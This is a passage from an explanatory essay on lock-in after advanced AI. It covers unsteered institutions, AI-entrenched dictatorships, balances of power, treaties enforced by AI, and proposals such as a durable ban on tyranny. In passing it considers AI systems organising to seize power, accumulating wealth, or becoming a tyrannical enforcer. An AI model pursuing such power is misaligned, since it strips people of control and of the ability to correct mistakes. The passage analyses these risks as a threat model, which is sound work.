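If nobody steered the world's institutions, there would be no chosen goal to copy or enforce. Companies and governments could keep rising and falling, but people would continue to have little say in any of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Governments keep moving money to whatever is causing the most public outrage. Economists who could forecast slower dangers leave, and after some decades nobody in government can plan far ahead. Rebuilding that ability would then cost more than any institution had reason to spend.

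An end state in which nobody controls the institutions seems less likely to last than the others. Changing it would require great sacrifices, but a disaster might persuade governments to accept them. The institutions would also have nobody to defend them against an ambitious general or a well-organised group of AI systems.

A small human ruling group would have a strong reason to make its power last. Hadshar expects extreme concentration of power to reinforce itself, because those in charge could use their lead in AI to protect their position. MacAskill imagines Stalin training AI copies of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of a person could come into conflict, because each would want things for itself. A single ruler who never aged could still die in an accident. Ten-year-olds in rich countries have a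 yearly risk of death of roughly 0.01%, among the lowest of any age. A ruler who kept that risk would have a 50% chance of living about 7,000 years.

People's best hope under such a group would be that the rulers changed their minds. MacAskill thinks this is possible but unlikely, since a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments and is more likely than most people to be cruel or narcissistic. Rulers might also be able to alter their own minds so that they could never abandon their beliefs. They might design their subjects, human or artificial, to support the regime sincerely. The regime would then need little surveillance, because nobody would want to change it.

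In a lasting balance, many states, companies and AI systems would keep power because each could defend itself with few resources. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome both. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, especially between distant star systems. Until then, one unsafe member could be enough to end the balance. If any one of ten powers could end it, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, and the balance would have an even chance of ending within about 69 years.

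Treaties could lower that risk. Two countries might give all their military AI systems the goal of enforcing a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country could use the same technology to make an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation harmed the country itself. Such a commitment might deter enemies for centuries, but a false alarm could trigger retaliation that destroys everyone.

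In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful about a world with many centres of power. They imagine markets and elected governments extending across many planets, with looser common rules at the higher levels. MacAskill fears that whoever first claims resources in space will keep them for good. Goldstein and Salib answer that first owners often lose their position through trade, competition and inventions. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and Carnegie's steel business were once very powerful, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

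Those examples depend partly on conditions that AI might remove. The US government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil, and Rockefeller and Carnegie grew old and gave away much of their money. Trade can move resources to better uses without reducing the first owner's wealth, because he is paid for what he sells. An owner that never died and reinvested everything would be much harder to displace, as the calculation of AI systems' growing share of wealth suggests. Still, a balance of power would give people the best chance of correcting a mistake, because a reform that failed in one country could succeed in another.

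### Whether some lock-in would be good

The best reason for keeping choices open is that people have often been wrong about morality. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified the amendment before the Civil War made it irrelevant. If an AI system had been able to enforce the amendment forever, later generations could not have corrected it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that AI could lock in today's values and prevent further moral progress.

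But some kinds of lock-in might protect that progress. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters had seen parliament hand its powers to Hitler in 1933 and wanted to stop a future majority from doing the same. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

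A serious problem with such a rule is who would enforce it. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend perhaps centuries debating what to do next. Hanson objects that any central power able to limit competition for that long could itself lock in its values. MacAskill has also proposed "viatopia", his term for a society on course for an excellent future that it has not yet defined. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. They would rather adapt markets and democracy, which already have ways to correct mistakes.

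An AI system that enforced only a ban on tyranny would need less power than one that ran the world, but it would still need enough to stop the strongest government. Dividing enforcement among several countries' AI systems would reduce the danger of the enforcer becoming the tyrant. Requiring people to renew the ban from time to time would let them correct it if it turned out badly, but it would also give aspiring tyrants repeated chances to end it. If people voted on renewal every 50 years and had a 95% chance of renewing the ban each time, it would have only an even chance of lasting about 700 years. A tyranny that could make itself permanent would have to succeed only once, which is a good reason to make the ban much harder to repeal than an ordinary law.
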